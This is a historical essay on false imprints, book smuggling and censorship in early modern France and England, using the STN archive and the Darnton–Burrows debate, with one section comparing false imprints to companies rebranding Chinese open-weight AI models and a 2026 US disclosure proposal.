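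Printers also combined these tricks. Éléazar Mangeant of Caen sold pirated plays between 1648 and 1682, many of them under the name of an invented Amsterdam publisher, "Raphaël Smith". In Grenoble, Philippe Charvys sometimes put a sphere on his title pages to pass for a Dutch pirate. Other pirates hardly hid at all, and printed "following the copy printed at Paris" on the title page to assure buyers that the text was good. Riffaud thinks the disguises mattered little to buyers of plays and mostly helped printers avoid seizure by the book police or the Paris booksellers' guild. That is probably right for cheap copies of Molière, but less so for a book like Montesquieu's, whose readers had heard there was an uncut version.

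### How bibliographers identify a printer

Printers decorated their books with woodcut ornaments. Weil collected photocopies of ornaments from books whose printers she knew and compared them with those in books of doubtful origin. She could not rely on her memory because many ornaments looked nearly the same. Dutch printing was fairly easy to recognize this way because Dutch printers had a limited stock of blocks.

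Printers' working habits also reveal a book's origin. Each folded section of a book has marks, called signatures, at the foot of its opening pages to help the binder keep the sections in order. Paris workshops numbered signatures with Roman numerals, Dutch workshops used Arabic numerals, and printers in Normandy and Lyon used either. Folding methods also varied by region. The Mangeant family in Caen kept using an old-fashioned half-sheet format into the 1680s, and Riffaud says that this format, together with poor paper, bad inking and cramped pages, almost always points to their shop. Paris printers usually set a new play's dedication and preface last, on separate sheets, whereas a pirate copying the finished book could print it straight through.

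Some imprints contain mistakes that no real publisher would have made. Weil found the name of the Amsterdam firm Wetstein misspelled as "Westein" and "Westeing". Printers in Rouen were still using Henri Desbordes's name in 1739, although he had died in 1722. A press at Trévoux, near Lyon, had no letter w, so it put two v's together in a supposedly Dutch address.

Watermarks can show that the date in an imprint is false. Most surviving copies of one edition of Prévost's novel *Le Philosophe anglois*, dated "Amsterdam, 1744" but printed in Rouen, have watermarks later than 1746. An edition of another of his novels is dated 1756 but has a 1772 watermark.

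All this evidence has limits. Printers lent and sold their blocks, and some copied others'. In 1663 Antoine Beaujollin of Lyon ordered an imitation of the Paris ornament for his piracy of Molière's *L'Étourdi*, and Riffaud says a reader almost needs a magnifying glass to tell the two apart. Booksellers in The Hague and Amsterdam used the same material for years, and Weil does not know whether they shared it or hired the same printers. She recommends naming a town or a group of printers rather than one man. Experts also disagree about who printed some books. The Short-Title Catalogue Netherlands entry for *Recueil de diverses pieces, servant a l'histoire de Henry III* records that one bibliographer attributes a 1663 Marteau edition of the Henri III documents to the Elzeviers in Amsterdam and another to Adriaan Vlacq in The Hague.

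Weil came to think that contemporaries could identify a printer at least as easily as she could. If so, the Brussels printers who told investigators in 1689 that they couldn't recognize one another's work may have been protecting a colleague. It would also mean that many false imprints survived because officials did not care to find out who had really printed the books. Her method works less well for books from 1745 to 1750, which suggests to her that by then printers were trying harder to deceive.

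### How much "foreign" printing was foreign

Weil examined more than 700 small-format editions from 1728 to 1750 whose title pages name Dutch publishers, excluding obviously invented publishers such as Marteau. About 90 came from Rouen alone, and others from Paris, Lyon and Trévoux. She found that most of the apparently foreign editions of novels were French.

Counting foreign title pages exaggerates the foreign trade, at least for French fiction in these decades, because these books did not come from an offshore press. The STN's accounts are better evidence because they record what the firm sent and to whom.

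A false imprint can make a domestic book look foreign or a foreign book look domestic. In 1674 a Paris printer published Molière's last play, *Le Malade imaginaire*, under the Amsterdam address of Daniel Elzevier, while a Dutch printer published the same version under the address of a Paris bookseller.

Many of the French books with false Dutch imprints were copies of real Dutch ones. Paupie of The Hague published the memoirs of the maréchal de Berwick in 1737. French printers reprinted them twice that year with his name on the title page, and Rouen printers reprinted them in 1739 and 1741 under an Amsterdam address. Dutch booksellers distrusted the Rouen printers, who could flood France with copies before the Dutch edition reached Paris. The French printers had little to fear from the guild, since no French bookseller held a privilege for a book first published in Holland. One imported copy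 could be enough for a French press to reprint a book, so seizing later copies at customs would not have stopped it.

### The House inquiry into Chinese models

A company can do something similar to what the Rouen printers did by downloading an open-weight model, adapting and renaming it, and building it into a product that does not mention the original. The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China made this a central concern of a report in November 2026, arguing that what people have made from a model is far harder to trace than a piece of telecoms equipment. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the inquiry began in April and covered the models' origin and training, and how companies acquire them.

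The committees looked closely at three American companies. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives the main findings:

| Company | What it used | Was the origin public? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Airbnb | Customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen, on servers in the US, for an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day and for summaries of about 250,000 support cases and calls a day | Yes, the chief executive had announced the use of Qwen |
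| DoorDash | 25 Chinese model families, each costing at least $5,000 to run | Partly |
| Anysphere | A base model from Moonshot, for Composer 2, its flagship model in the Cursor coding tool | Only after an outside developer identified it |

Airbnb was open about using Qwen. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company preferred Qwen to ChatGPT for customer service because it was "fast and cheap", according to The Wire China's *Cheap and Open Source Chinese AI Models Are Taking Off* (2025). The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) quoted those words in its letter to the company opening the inquiry.

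DoorDash told the committees that it could stop using most of its Chinese models almost at once, but that replacing one of them, part of a larger system, could take up to six months. A co-founder had said publicly that the company sent some internal tasks to Moonshot's Kimi. Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid a Chinese developer or had a contract with one. The use of such models is hard to measure because free downloads create no sales records.

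Anysphere is the only one of the three that sold a product without naming the Chinese model inside it. It released Composer 2 in spring 2026 as its own model, comparable to the best from OpenAI and Anthropic at a fraction of the cost. It disclosed the link to Kimi later, according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. The committees called their cases "illustrative, not exhaustive", and Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no accusation of lawbreaking in the first 20 or so of the report's 50 pages. Because the committees picked the three companies, these cases cannot show how common concealment is, though Anysphere's shows that it is possible and that it did not last long there.

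### Who hides what, and from whom

The Chinese developers in these cases are open about who they are. Alibaba and Moonshot release models under their own names and publish papers on how they built them. Chan cited such a paper on the design of Moonshot's models in written testimony to the House select committee. Moonshot's license for Kimi K2 requires the largest commercial users to display the model's name in their products. A printer of banned books had good reason to stay unknown to the French police, but an AI developer that gives its weights away wants people to know who made them.

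If a company conceals a model's origin, it does so later, at home, and mainly from its customers, so Marteau is a poor comparison for Composer 2. Stam's Bible is a bit closer because it was also foreign work under a domestic name. But Stam used Barker's name without the right to do so, while Anysphere put its own name on a model it had developed further.

The closest parallel may be an ordinary, legal practice in which an honest imprint named the publisher, who often hired someone else to print the book. In 1723 the Paris bookseller Mazuel published Chardin's *Voyages*, and only the ornaments show that it was printed in Rouen. Mazuel and Anysphere both used their real names, but buyers did not learn who else had done part of the work.

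Huart and Clousier's customers would pay for a book because they thought it came from Amsterdam. By contrast, few American companies would expect to gain customers by advertising that a product runs on a Chinese model, and some might lose them.

### Printers' names and the US disclosure proposal

Governments tried to make printers identify themselves. The French Edict of Moulins of 1566 required a printer to put his name and address in the book along with the royal permission. In England the Star Chamber decree of 1637 demanded the names of both printer and author, and the Licensing Act of 1662 kept the rule for printers. These laws gave the state someone to punish if a book proved offensive.

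In November 2026, American officials were considering making companies such as Airbnb disclose their use of Chinese AI models on their websites. The Treasury Department and the White House science office had discussed the idea, three people told Reuters (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). The officials hoped to discourage the use of these models without imposing restrictions that would anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule. Airbnb responded that its AI runs "overwhelmingly" on American models and that it uses the few Chinese ones only through approved providers in the United States. The House chairmen proposed an "AI bill of materials", a list that would tell a buyer which models are inside a product.

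The American rule would give customers, investors and politicians a reason to put pressure on a company such as Airbnb. Unlike the old rules, it would not help identify a culprit, because using a Chinese model is generally legal and who runs Airbnb is already public knowledge.

The American proposal would probably also be easier to enforce. Stam worked beyond the reach of English law, but the proposal is aimed at companies with offices in the United States that cannot easily trade under a false name. However, a company can only disclose what it knows, and one that buys a chatbot from a supplier that has adapted and renamed Qwen may not know it has anything to disclose. A bill of materials would help if every supplier along the way filled it in honestly.

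The rule could also make concealment more common. Chesky praised Qwen in public, and six months later received a letter from Congress quoting that praise. If disclosure is meant to embarrass companies, the next chief executive has a reason to say nothing, or to buy from a supplier that doesn't mention where its model came from. Printers faced a similar but harsher choice, because they could lose their shops for putting their true names on illegal books. The officials' plan, as Reuters described it, included no penalty for a company that left a model off its list.

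## Smuggling banned books: methods, prices and border controls

A false imprint could hide who printed a book, but the book still had to get into France. The STN, whose archive supplies most of the evidence on this trade, was about fifty kilometers by road from Pontarlier, the first sizeable French town. The Jura mountains and French customs lay between them. A bale that got past both still had to pass inspection by booksellers in the customer's town.

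### From Neuchâtel to a French bookshop

A typical bale for a bookseller in Lyon in the mid-1770s held loose printed sheets, because customers bought books unbound and took them to a binder. Packers often made mistakes, and Inderwildi describes a register the STN kept of damaged, lost and forgotten sheets that its customers wanted replaced. Wagoners refused bales of under fifty pounds, and smaller packages went by coach at a much higher price, so booksellers saved orders until they had enough for a bale. They paid the driver in cash on delivery and constantly complained about the cost.

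Loose sheets were easy to hide. According to a New York Review of Books review of Robert Darnton's *A Literary Tour de France*, the STN's agents put the sheets of an illegal book under those of a legal one, so a pornographic novel might travel beneath a Bible. A fifty-pound bale held well over a thousand sheets. An officer had to go through all of them to be sure of the contents, and some took bribes to look less carefully.

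The road from Neuchâtel climbs to Les Verrières, the last Swiss village, then drops to Pontarlier. In *Trottez, Lumières !*, another review of Darnton's book, Triquenaux calls Pontarlier the best example of how smugglers set up their networks. Publishers had two main ways of getting a bale of books past customs there.

One method was to avoid the customs post by having porters carry the bales over the mountain passes on their backs, fifty pounds at a time. The books could still be seized after crossing the border, because France also had customs lines inside the country. Pontarlier was in Franche-Comté, one of the "provinces deemed foreign", which paid duties on their trade with the rest of the kingdom, as Banderier (2020) explains in *Imprimeurs*. The General Farm, the private company that collected customs for the crown, had inspectors patrolling the roads, who received a reward and a share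 of any goods they confiscated.

Smugglers could also drive down the main road with genuine papers. Customs officers sealed the bale and gave the driver an *acquit à caution*, a permit that protected the bale from inspection until it reached its destination. There the nearest official bookdealer was supposed to check the books and sign the back of the permit, which the driver took back to the border as proof of the check. Darnton (1971), in *Reading, Writing, and Publishing in Eighteenth-Century France*, shows that a dealer working with the publisher could easily abuse this system by signing the permit and then selling the illegal books himself or sending them on toward Paris for a commission.

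Provincial booksellers, the foreign printers' usual allies, were often willing to do this. In Lyon, the booksellers who inspected foreign shipments might also be customers of foreign publishers.

Nobody inspected books traveling between French towns, so once a dealer had signed the permit, the bale could go as far as a warehouse near Paris, usually in Versailles. Smugglers then carried small quantities into the capital in their breeches, in trunks with false bottoms and occasionally in the Paris police chief's coach.

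The two routes suited different goods. Porters were slow and could carry little, but they did not need a friendly official. A permit could cover a whole wagonload, so it was much cheaper per book if the dealer at the other end was reliable.

### Insurance and the price of a smuggled book

Publishers could pay smugglers to get their books across the mountains. History Today's *‘A Literary Tour de France’ by Robert Darnton review* describes smugglers who guaranteed safe passage and called the service "insurance". The insurer hired porters to take the books to an agreed place and charged a fee based on the value of the goods. If officers seized the books, he had to repay the publisher, and the porters could lose their freedom.

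Such a fee made sense only because Swiss books were so cheap. An unsigned memorandum to the French ministry, which Darnton quotes, put the Swiss price at between three liards and one sou per printed sheet (a sou was four liards, and 20 sous made a livre). The writer complained that French publishers often could not make a profit at two or three sous. At these prices, a book of 20 sheets (320 pages in the common octavo format) would cost 15 to 20 sous from a Swiss press and 40 to 60 sous from a French one.

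French tax policy caused some of this gap. In 1771 the government taxed paper at 20 sous a ream and then raised the tax to 30, but it exempted exports. By one estimate, a ream of good Auvergne paper cost 11 livres in Paris and 8 in Switzerland.

Banned books cost more than ordinary reprints even before they left Switzerland. When publishers swapped stock, they usually counted a banned sheet as worth one and a half or two ordinary ones. The table applies the lower rate to a 20-sheet book. The 15 percent insurance fee is an assumption, since fees varied with the route and the danger.

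| Cost per copy | Pirated novel | Banned book |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price at the press | 20 sous | 30 sous |
| Insurance at 15 percent | 3 sous | 4.5 sous |
| Cost once in France | 23 sous | 34.5 sous |
| Part due to illegality | 3 sous (13 percent) | 14.5 sous (42 percent) |

The cost of illegality here is everything above the 20 sous that an ordinary Swiss reprint cost at the press. At the higher swapping rate, it makes up 57 percent of the banned book's cost. The table leaves out transport because legal imports had that cost too, and including it would lower all these shares slightly. The bookseller's profit would not change them if he added the same percentage to every book.

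On these figures, a pirated novel entered France 17 sous below the cheapest Paris price, which left plenty for carriage and the bookseller's profit. Even if the insurance fee doubled, the gap would be 14 sous, so a government would have had to raise the smugglers' risks much further to make piracy unprofitable. Insurance mattered even less for banned books, because most of their extra cost came from the higher prices publishers could charge for a book that no French printer could legally supply.

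The memorandum's best example was the *Encyclopédie méthodique*, a new reference work from the Paris publisher Panckoucke. According to the writer, Panckoucke would have to charge 11 livres a volume to cover his costs, while a pirated Swiss edition could sell in Paris for 6 livres at a profit of 40 to 50 percent. The writer was arguing for the Paris trade and had reason to exaggerate, but the prices would have to be badly wrong for the Swiss edition to lose its advantage. Smuggling could add nearly 5 livres to the cost of each Swiss volume and it would still be cheaper.

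### Penalties and seizures

Smuggling a lawful book into France was an offense, and Banderier calls smuggling a banned one "le délit au carré", the offense squared. From 1777, a French bookseller who dealt in pirated editions risked a fine of 6,000 livres, about ten years' pay for a worker in the STN's printing shop, and could lose his trade if he did it again. Porters whom the police caught could be branded and sent to the galleys.

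In 1768 the Paris parlement sentenced a grocer's assistant named Josserand and a junk dealer named Lécuyer to the pillory, branding and the galleys for selling a few banned irreligious works, including *Le Christianisme dévoilé*, an attack on Christianity by the baron d'Holbach. Josserand got nine years in the galleys and Lécuyer got five. Lécuyer's wife got five years in a women's prison.

The punishments fell mostly on people like these. Jean-Charles-Pierre Lenoir, the Paris police chief for most of the years from 1774 to 1785, later wrote that his men could reach only the sellers and peddlers. The police locked the peddlers in the Bastille, but Lenoir thought this had little effect on such poor people, who often did not know who had written or printed the books they carried.

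Writers and publishers abroad were harder to catch, but in July 1784 French agents lured the marquis de Pelleport, who wrote scandalous pamphlets in London, across the Channel to Boulogne. He was imprisoned in the Bastille until October 1788.

France could also get a foreign government to punish a publisher. *The French Government and the Policing of the Extra-Territorial Print Trade, 1770-1789* (Seaward, 2013) uses diplomatic letters to follow one case from 1782. The firm run by Fauche's eldest son had printed Mirabeau's book against arrest by royal order, and about 13,000 copies were circulating in Europe. The comte de Vergennes, the French foreign minister, complained to Neuchâtel through his diplomat in Switzerland and the Prussian ambassador in Paris. The authorities jailed the three partners for three days, closed their shop for two months and confiscated the copies they found.

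The penalty was light, but it apparently deterred neighboring publishers. The STN sent only 23 copies of that book to French customers, and it sent France none of the 374 copies it handled of *Libertin de qualité*, a pornographic novel by Mirabeau from the same firm. Seaward takes this as evidence that a few well-chosen punishments made other publishers censor themselves. This fits the STN, a cautious firm that sold mostly ordinary books and needed its French customers, but a publisher that depended on scandalous books had less to lose. The penalty also came after the 13,000 copies had been printed.

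Seizures hurt the STN most when it sent bulky, expensive books, such as the illustrated work on crafts it lost at Dijon. Losing a few copies of a cheap novel was an ordinary cost of business.

### A tariff that stopped the trade

In September 1771 the French government put a duty of 60 livres per quintal (100 French pounds, or about 49 kilograms) on imported books in French and Latin. A quintal of books contained perhaps 2,500 to 3,000 printed sheets, worth 125 to 150 livres at the Swiss price of one sou each, so the duty was 40 to 50 percent of their value.

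The duty on imported books was meant to offset the tax on French paper. The STN and other foreign publishers immediately suspended shipments to France. After provincial booksellers lobbied hard, the government cut the duty to 20 livres in November 1771 and to 6 livres 10 sous, about 5 percent of the value, in 1773. It abolished the duty in 1775, and Swiss publishers soon recovered.

Smugglers could in theory have avoided the duty as they avoided the censors, but most of the trade was in ordinary books that traveled by wagon with customs papers. French booksellers and their foreign suppliers were exchanging stock at prices that could not absorb a tax of this size. The duty failed because the French booksellers could not afford it either.

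### The order of June 12, 1783

Twelve years later, on June 12, 1783, Vergennes tried a different method. He ordered the General Farm to send every shipment of foreign books to the Paris booksellers' guild for inspection before it went anywhere else. A crate from Geneva to Lyon now had to travel by way of Paris. The order did not change which books were legal or add any new penalty.

A smuggler who had worked for years with a friendly bookseller in Lyon now had to get his crates through inspection by the Paris guild, whose members had a strong incentive to find pirated editions and no reason to protect a provincial competitor. The Lyon bookseller could no longer sign the permit that had made the wagon route safe.

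Vergennes was targeting *libelles*, pamphlets that slandered the royal family and ministers. Earlier that year he had sent a police inspector, Receveur, to London to buy off Pelleport and a publisher there, who were threatening to print stories about Marie-Antoinette's sex life. They refused the money he offered, and the British government would not change its libel laws. By then Vergennes had spent two years pursuing such writers through Geneva, Neuchâtel and the German states, and he concluded that controlling the French border would work better.

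Some contemporaries suspected a commercial motive. The writer Louis-Sébastien Mercier told the STN that the pamphlets were a pretext and the real aim was money, and booksellers in Lyon blamed Panckoucke, who wanted to destroy Swiss competitors. Seaward thinks protecting French business was a secondary aim at most. Vergennes soon learned from protests how much the order was hurting French provincial booksellers, but he kept it. He also dropped the idea of a new import tax because it would hurt them further. This is a good argument that he was not acting from a general wish to protect French trade, though it does not rule out pressure from the Paris guild, which gained from the order.

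The effects appeared quickly. Booksellers in Lille were protesting by June 25 and later reported that they had to leave their imports to rot in a damp customs house. A dealer in Rouen wrote that even the short detour to Paris and back would ruin him. The Lyon booksellers claimed to have stopped all their book imports, which had totaled 2,000 quintals (nearly 100 tonnes) a year.

The STN sent an agent, J.-F. Bornand, to see what was left of its routes. Officers at Chapareillan, on the road from Savoy to Grenoble, seized all the books in his trunk and showed him the king's order to let none through. After talking to the Lyon booksellers, he advised the firm to give up on France. By mid-1785 it had stopped trying to reach Paris through smugglers in Geneva, Besançon, Dijon and other towns. It told a contact in Paris that it would not risk confiscation and fines. The only route it now knew of,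 it said, was to send books to the guild with a customs permit.

The STN's accounts show the same collapse. By January 1784 it was sending hardly anything to Geneva, where dealers had been forwarding many of its books to France. In 1785 and 1786 it sent about 2,500 books to towns in western France and almost none to the other provinces. Burrows and Curran found that the firm turned toward Italy and northern and eastern Europe instead.

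### How much of the decline was due to the order

The STN also had many customers who did not pay their bills in these years, and the glut of collected editions hurt the whole industry. The New York Review of Books places the firm's partial bankruptcy after the French measures of 1783, but the sequence alone does not show that the measures caused it.

The pattern of the STN's sales is better evidence. A shortage of money alone would have reduced sales everywhere, but the STN lost France and Geneva while it looked for customers elsewhere. Other offshore presses also declined. Seaward points to falling output at Samuel Fauche's press in Neuchâtel and among the printers of Lausanne, and the publishing society at Bouillon, north of the French border, issued only about twenty books between 1784 and 1793. Overproduction affected all these presses and might explain some of the decline, but it does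 not explain why a firm would lose one country so suddenly. The STN probably lost its French market because of the order, even if overproduction also helped to ruin the firm.

The border was never completely closed. Some booksellers asked for permission to receive their books directly, and officials often agreed. In June 1784 a dealer in Liège complained that customs had stopped a bundle of his books on its way to Turin and sent it to Paris. He was surprised, because several of his crates had crossed France without trouble since the order.

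The Lyon bookseller Jean-André Périsse-Duluc gave the government a list of eleven ways to get around the order, but he wanted it repealed and so had a motive to call it useless. A remark in the STN's letter to Paris is more convincing because the firm had nothing to gain by it. The firm wrote that it did not know what route the other printers in Neuchâtel, Lausanne and Bern were using, so it evidently believed they still had one.

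Seaward also counts how often French officials took action over foreign books. The number peaked in 1782 and fell steadily from 1784, which she takes as a sign that the government had the trade under control. This is weak evidence, because in 1783 Vergennes also decided to ignore all but the worst foreign publications. When his diplomats warned him about a pamphlet on Marie-Antoinette by the abbé Duvernet, he told them to leave it alone because so few copies existed. This policy would have lowered the count even if just as many books had been arriving. The STN's sales figures avoid this problem because they record books sold rather than official action.

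Vergennes got much of what he wanted. After 1783 no major new *libelle* appeared until early 1789, when the comtesse de La Motte published her account of the scandal over a diamond necklace that swindlers had obtained in the queen's name.

The order lasted about three years in practice. In November 1785 the government exempted books that were only passing through France, and by the end of 1786 foreign books were entering more freely again. Vergennes died in February 1787, and by May officials were no longer willing to accept the damage to provincial booksellers. Darnton thinks the order may have hurt legal publishing too, because provincial dealers swapped French books for foreign ones, so when imports fell, exports fell as well.

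For a few years, the French state made its border hard to cross for a whole class of foreign books. It could do so because the book trade, unlike the distribution of model files, depended on wagonloads of paper that moved along a few good roads with official permits. The state also had to accept that its own booksellers would suffer losses.

### English ports

England tried to channel book imports through a few inspectors long before Vergennes did. The Star Chamber decree of 1637 required anyone who imported books to give the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Bishop of London a written list of them before putting them on sale. Nobody could open a bale unless an appointee of the archbishop or bishop and officers of the Stationers' Company were present. These rules applied to foreign books in general, and the decree also banned imports in English.

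The Licensing Act of 1662 kept the inspections and added a requirement that importers bring printed books in through the port of London unless the archbishop or bishop gave special permission. As in France after 1783, this gave the inspection to a guild whose members competed with the importers. Bibles from Amsterdam still arrived in large numbers, because Dutch ships could land goods at night along much of the coast and avoid inspection.

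Smugglers were already using the ports a century before the decree. In 1531 the lord chancellor, Thomas More, captured George Constantine, who brought Protestant books into England from Antwerp. More held him in the stocks at his own house in Chelsea. Constantine named the shipman who was carrying the books and described the marks on the bales, which allowed More to intercept them. Constantine then escaped and went back to Antwerp.

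John Lilburne, later a leader of the radical Levellers, was one of the first people accused of such smuggling after the 1637 decree. The authorities arrested him in December 1637, on his return from Holland, and charged him with having Puritan books printed there and shipped to England. The main witness was Edmund Chillington, a button-seller who was himself under arrest for dealing in such books. Lilburne denied the charge and refused to take the court's oath. In February 1638 the Star Chamber fined him £500 and sentenced him to be whipped through the streets and pilloried. He stayed in prison until Parliament released him in 1640.

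## How much banned reading got through

Edmund Chillington, the main witness against Lilburne, swore that Lilburne had printed ten or twelve thousand books in Holland. Nobody can now check that figure or tell how many of the books reached England, who read them or whether they changed anything.

Offshore books could defeat a licensing system in four ways, and arguments about them often slide from one to another:

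- Copies in circulation: people inside the country can buy banned books in large numbers.
- Readers reached: the books get to a broad public as well as to a few collectors and officials.
- The state's rules: the government starts to allow what it used to forbid, because it cannot keep the books out.
- Politics: reading the books turns people against the government.

Offshore presses could succeed by one measure without succeeding by another. A few copies that reached lawyers and ministers could matter more to politics than thousands in a warehouse, and a government might relax its rules to win back work for its own printers even if few people read banned books. Pirated editions complicate the count of banned copies, because most reprinted a text that a French censor had already approved.

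### Darnton's list of forbidden books

Robert Darnton found the STN's archive in 1965. In *The Forbidden Best-Sellers of Pre-Revolutionary France* (1995) he tried to establish which banned books French readers wanted most. He left out pirated editions and listed only works that the French authorities treated as plainly illegal, 720 titles in total. Booksellers called them all "philosophical books", whether they were atheist treatises, pornography or scandalous lives of royal mistresses.

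He then picked French booksellers who ordered from the STN and counted the copies they asked for. The total was 28,212 copies of 457 works, according to FBTEE's *Project design notes* (2012), the guide to a database that other historians later built from the same archive.

Darnton thought the STN's customers could represent much of France because publishers swapped so many books that each could draw on much the same "floating stock". Booksellers also could not return unsold copies, so they ordered cautiously. He checked his results against Paris customs seizures, inventories from police raids and other Swiss publishers' catalogs of forbidden books. According to a review of his book in The New York Review of Books, these sources generally supported him.

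Louis-Sébastien Mercier's *The Year 2440*, a novel about a reformed Paris of the future, came first on Darnton's list, followed by the life of Madame du Barry and d'Holbach's *Système de la nature*. Darnton argued that the scandalous books in particular had helped cause the Revolution by destroying respect for the monarchy. In 1787 the minister Calonne proposed a tax plan that might have rescued the crown's finances, and Darnton thought that libels and old stories about Louis XV's sex life had helped turn the public against the plan.

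Scandalous books are less prominent in a ranking by author than in a ranking by title. Burrows (2023), in *The Most Popular Authors of Enlightenment France*, reworked Darnton's figures after noticing that Darnton had credited the du Barry book to two different writers. Voltaire leads with 3,545 copies, followed by d'Holbach and his collaborators with 2,903. Individual scandalous titles did well, but Voltaire had written far more books.

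### What the STN delivered

Simon Burrows and Mark Curran built the database to record books that moved. They counted an order only if they had evidence that the STN had sent the copies.

Curran (2013), in *Beyond the Forbidden Best-Sellers of Pre-Revolutionary France*, undermined the idea of a floating stock that stretched from Amsterdam to Avignon. He found that over 90 percent of the books came from the STN's own presses or from elsewhere in French-speaking Switzerland. Of more than 400,000 copies, he could identify only 16,542 as Belgian, British, Dutch or French.

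The STN told customers that it could supply anything of importance, but some noticed that it couldn't. In 1772 Malherbe, a dealer in Loudun, forwarded a letter from a client who reminded the STN of its boasts and wanted two of d'Holbach's attacks on religion, *La Contagion sacrée* and *Le Christianisme dévoilé*. The STN handled neither until after 1775, when Genevan editions became available. But Josserand and Lécuyer had gone to the galleys for selling *Le Christianisme dévoilé* in Paris in 1768, so copies were reaching France by some other route. The STN's records therefore miss some of the most radical books, which came mainly from the Dutch side.

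The accounts also show a decline that is not visible in Darnton's table, because he added two decades together. Voltaire, the STN's best-selling author in the 1770s, sold 13,601 books in that decade and 1,954 in the 1780s. D'Holbach's sales fell from 2,645 to 203. Burrows dates the end of the firm's clandestine trade with France to about 1778, five years before the order that sent foreign books through Paris. France remained the STN's largest market until the early 1780s, so most of the books the firm still sent there were presumably less dangerous.

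Burrows, in *Forgotten Best-Sellers of Pre-Revolutionary France*, then tried to measure the whole illegal trade. His best source was the records of an amnesty that the crown offered in August 1777 to legalize the pirated books already in French shops. Inspectors stamped the books, and the surviving records, from forty towns, list just over 416,000 stamped copies. The crown also created a license, the *permission simple*, which let a printer reprint certain established titles without an exclusive right. Burrows used these records, together with surviving editions and older counts, to estimate how many copies of each kind of book circulated between 1769 and 1789.

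| Kind of book | Estimated copies | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pirated editions of titles that the new license covered | 12 million | Surviving editions and stamped stock |
| Books with tacit permission | 3.7 million | 3,663 recorded editions, at 1,000 copies each |
| "Libertine" books (Darnton's philosophical books) | Just under 3 million | Darnton's list compared with banned books stored in the Bastille |

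Pirated editions of other titles would add several million more. Burrows concludes that libertine books made up about a tenth of the illegal and semi-legal trade and at most 5 percent of all books entering circulation. He agrees with Darnton that about half the books sold in France were illegal in some way, but well over three-quarters of the illegal ones were pirated editions.

The most common pirated book that the inspectors stamped was *L'Ange conducteur*, a Catholic prayer manual first published in 1681. The second most common was also a book of Christian devotion. The contents of these books probably worried few French officials.

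### Darnton's reply

In *Review of The French Book Trade in Enlightenment Europe, 1769-1794*, Darnton (2012) praised the database and accepted part of the criticism. He wrote that he should not have implied that the STN's network of alliances extended far beyond Switzerland, but he objected strongly to treating all the firm's deliveries alike.

His best argument concerns wholesalers. Pierre Gosse of The Hague sold most of his books in France and England, but the database records everything he bought from the STN as going to The Hague. The typographical society of Bern resold STN books at the Frankfurt and Leipzig fairs. The database's split between Swiss and French customers therefore shows only where the books went first. Darnton (2016), in *La demande de livres en France (1769-1789)*, estimates that at least a quarter of the firm's business went to Swiss houses that sent the books on to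 destinations nobody can trace.

Darnton also distrusts totals that include customers who bought once and never came back. The STN sent 14 copies of *Candide* to Russia and none to Spain, Britain or the Netherlands, but this doesn't mean that only Russians wanted to read Voltaire. The firm's top seller across Europe, at 16,787 copies, was a 72-page pamphlet that Rilliet de Saussure had paid it to print about his family lawsuit. The database's designers expected this problem and let users exclude the STN's own editions.

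Curran and Burrows think a delivery is better evidence than an order, while Darnton thinks an order better reflects what readers wanted, since the STN often ran out of stock. Deliveries seem the better guide to how much got through, because booksellers sometimes ordered books that did not exist. One dealer, Bruzard de Mauvelain, asked for two libels on Marie-Antoinette that, according to Burrows, nobody had written. According to The New York Review of Books, Darnton has since admitted that one unreliable client led him to overestimate sales of the attacks on Louis XV.

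In his later work Darnton counted legal and illegal books together, using orders from 18 provincial booksellers for 1,145 titles. Leaving out the STN's own editions, the most ordered book was a Protestant psalter, with 2,036 copies, followed by the life of Madame du Barry with 1,001 and *The Year 2440* with 691. The psalter ranks first because of the STN's Protestant customers, so the list can't be used to judge religious reading in a Catholic country. But scandal and philosophy rank high even with legal books included, which is hard to reconcile with the view that demand for them was negligible.

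The two sides disagree less about banned books than they seem to. Darnton wrote in 2012 that he could not measure how important forbidden books were in the trade as a whole. Burrows has tried to, but his total of 3 million depends on Darnton's list and on several extrapolations, and a different assumption in any of them would change the total.

Neither historian can say much about Paris from this archive. The leading Paris booksellers refused to deal with the STN, which they regarded as a pirate, and the one who handled a fair number of its books, Pierre Desauges, was probably a police spy. None of the STN's main accounts survive from June 1787 to May 1790, the years when the monarchy collapsed. Other publishers' papers exist, including those of the Luchtmans firm in Leiden, whose trading network Curran found strikingly different from the STN's.

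### Tacit permission and Malesherbes

French officials knew that banned books were getting in and adjusted the rules, mainly by granting tacit permission. A censor still read the manuscript, but the publisher received no exclusive right and usually had to put a false foreign address on the title page. The police also allowed some books by informal agreement, and no register of these exists.

Tacit permission protected officials too. After the scandal over Helvétius's *De l'esprit*, Jean-Pierre Tercier, the censor who had approved it, lost that post and his senior position in the foreign ministry. A full privilege implied that the king stood behind a book. *Royal Book Censorship on the Eve of Revolution (May-December 1788)* describes the same problem thirty years later, when an author, Bouche, wanted a privilege for an essay on tax exemptions in Provence. The censor, Cadet de Saineville, suspected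 that such exemptions would soon end, but the government was not ready to admit it, so he thought it awkward to recommend the king's seal.

Malesherbes, who ran the book administration in the 1750s, thought the strict rules had failed. His *Mémoires sur la librairie et sur la liberté de la presse* (1979 edition) condemned censorship as arbitrary and proposed changes to the book trade. He argued that severity could no longer work because the public was too eager for books, and that bans could be enforced only if there were very few of them. In 1788 he wrote that a man who had read only books published with the government's express approval would be almost a century behind his contemporaries.

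This was the judgment of the official who knew the system best. He was also defending himself, because he wrote the first of these papers around 1759, just after the Helvétius affair had made his leniency look reckless. But he still held the same view nearly thirty years later.

Malesherbes had acted on it as well. In 1752 the crown suppressed the first volumes of the *Encyclopédie* and ordered the seizure of Diderot's papers. Malesherbes reportedly warned Diderot and hid the papers in his own house. The crown revoked the work's privilege in 1759, but its chief publisher, André-François Le Breton, went on printing it in Paris. The last ten volumes of text came out in 1765 under the name of Samuel Fauche of Neuchâtel, who helped found the STN four years later. They passed for Swiss imports, although Paris workers had been paid to print them.

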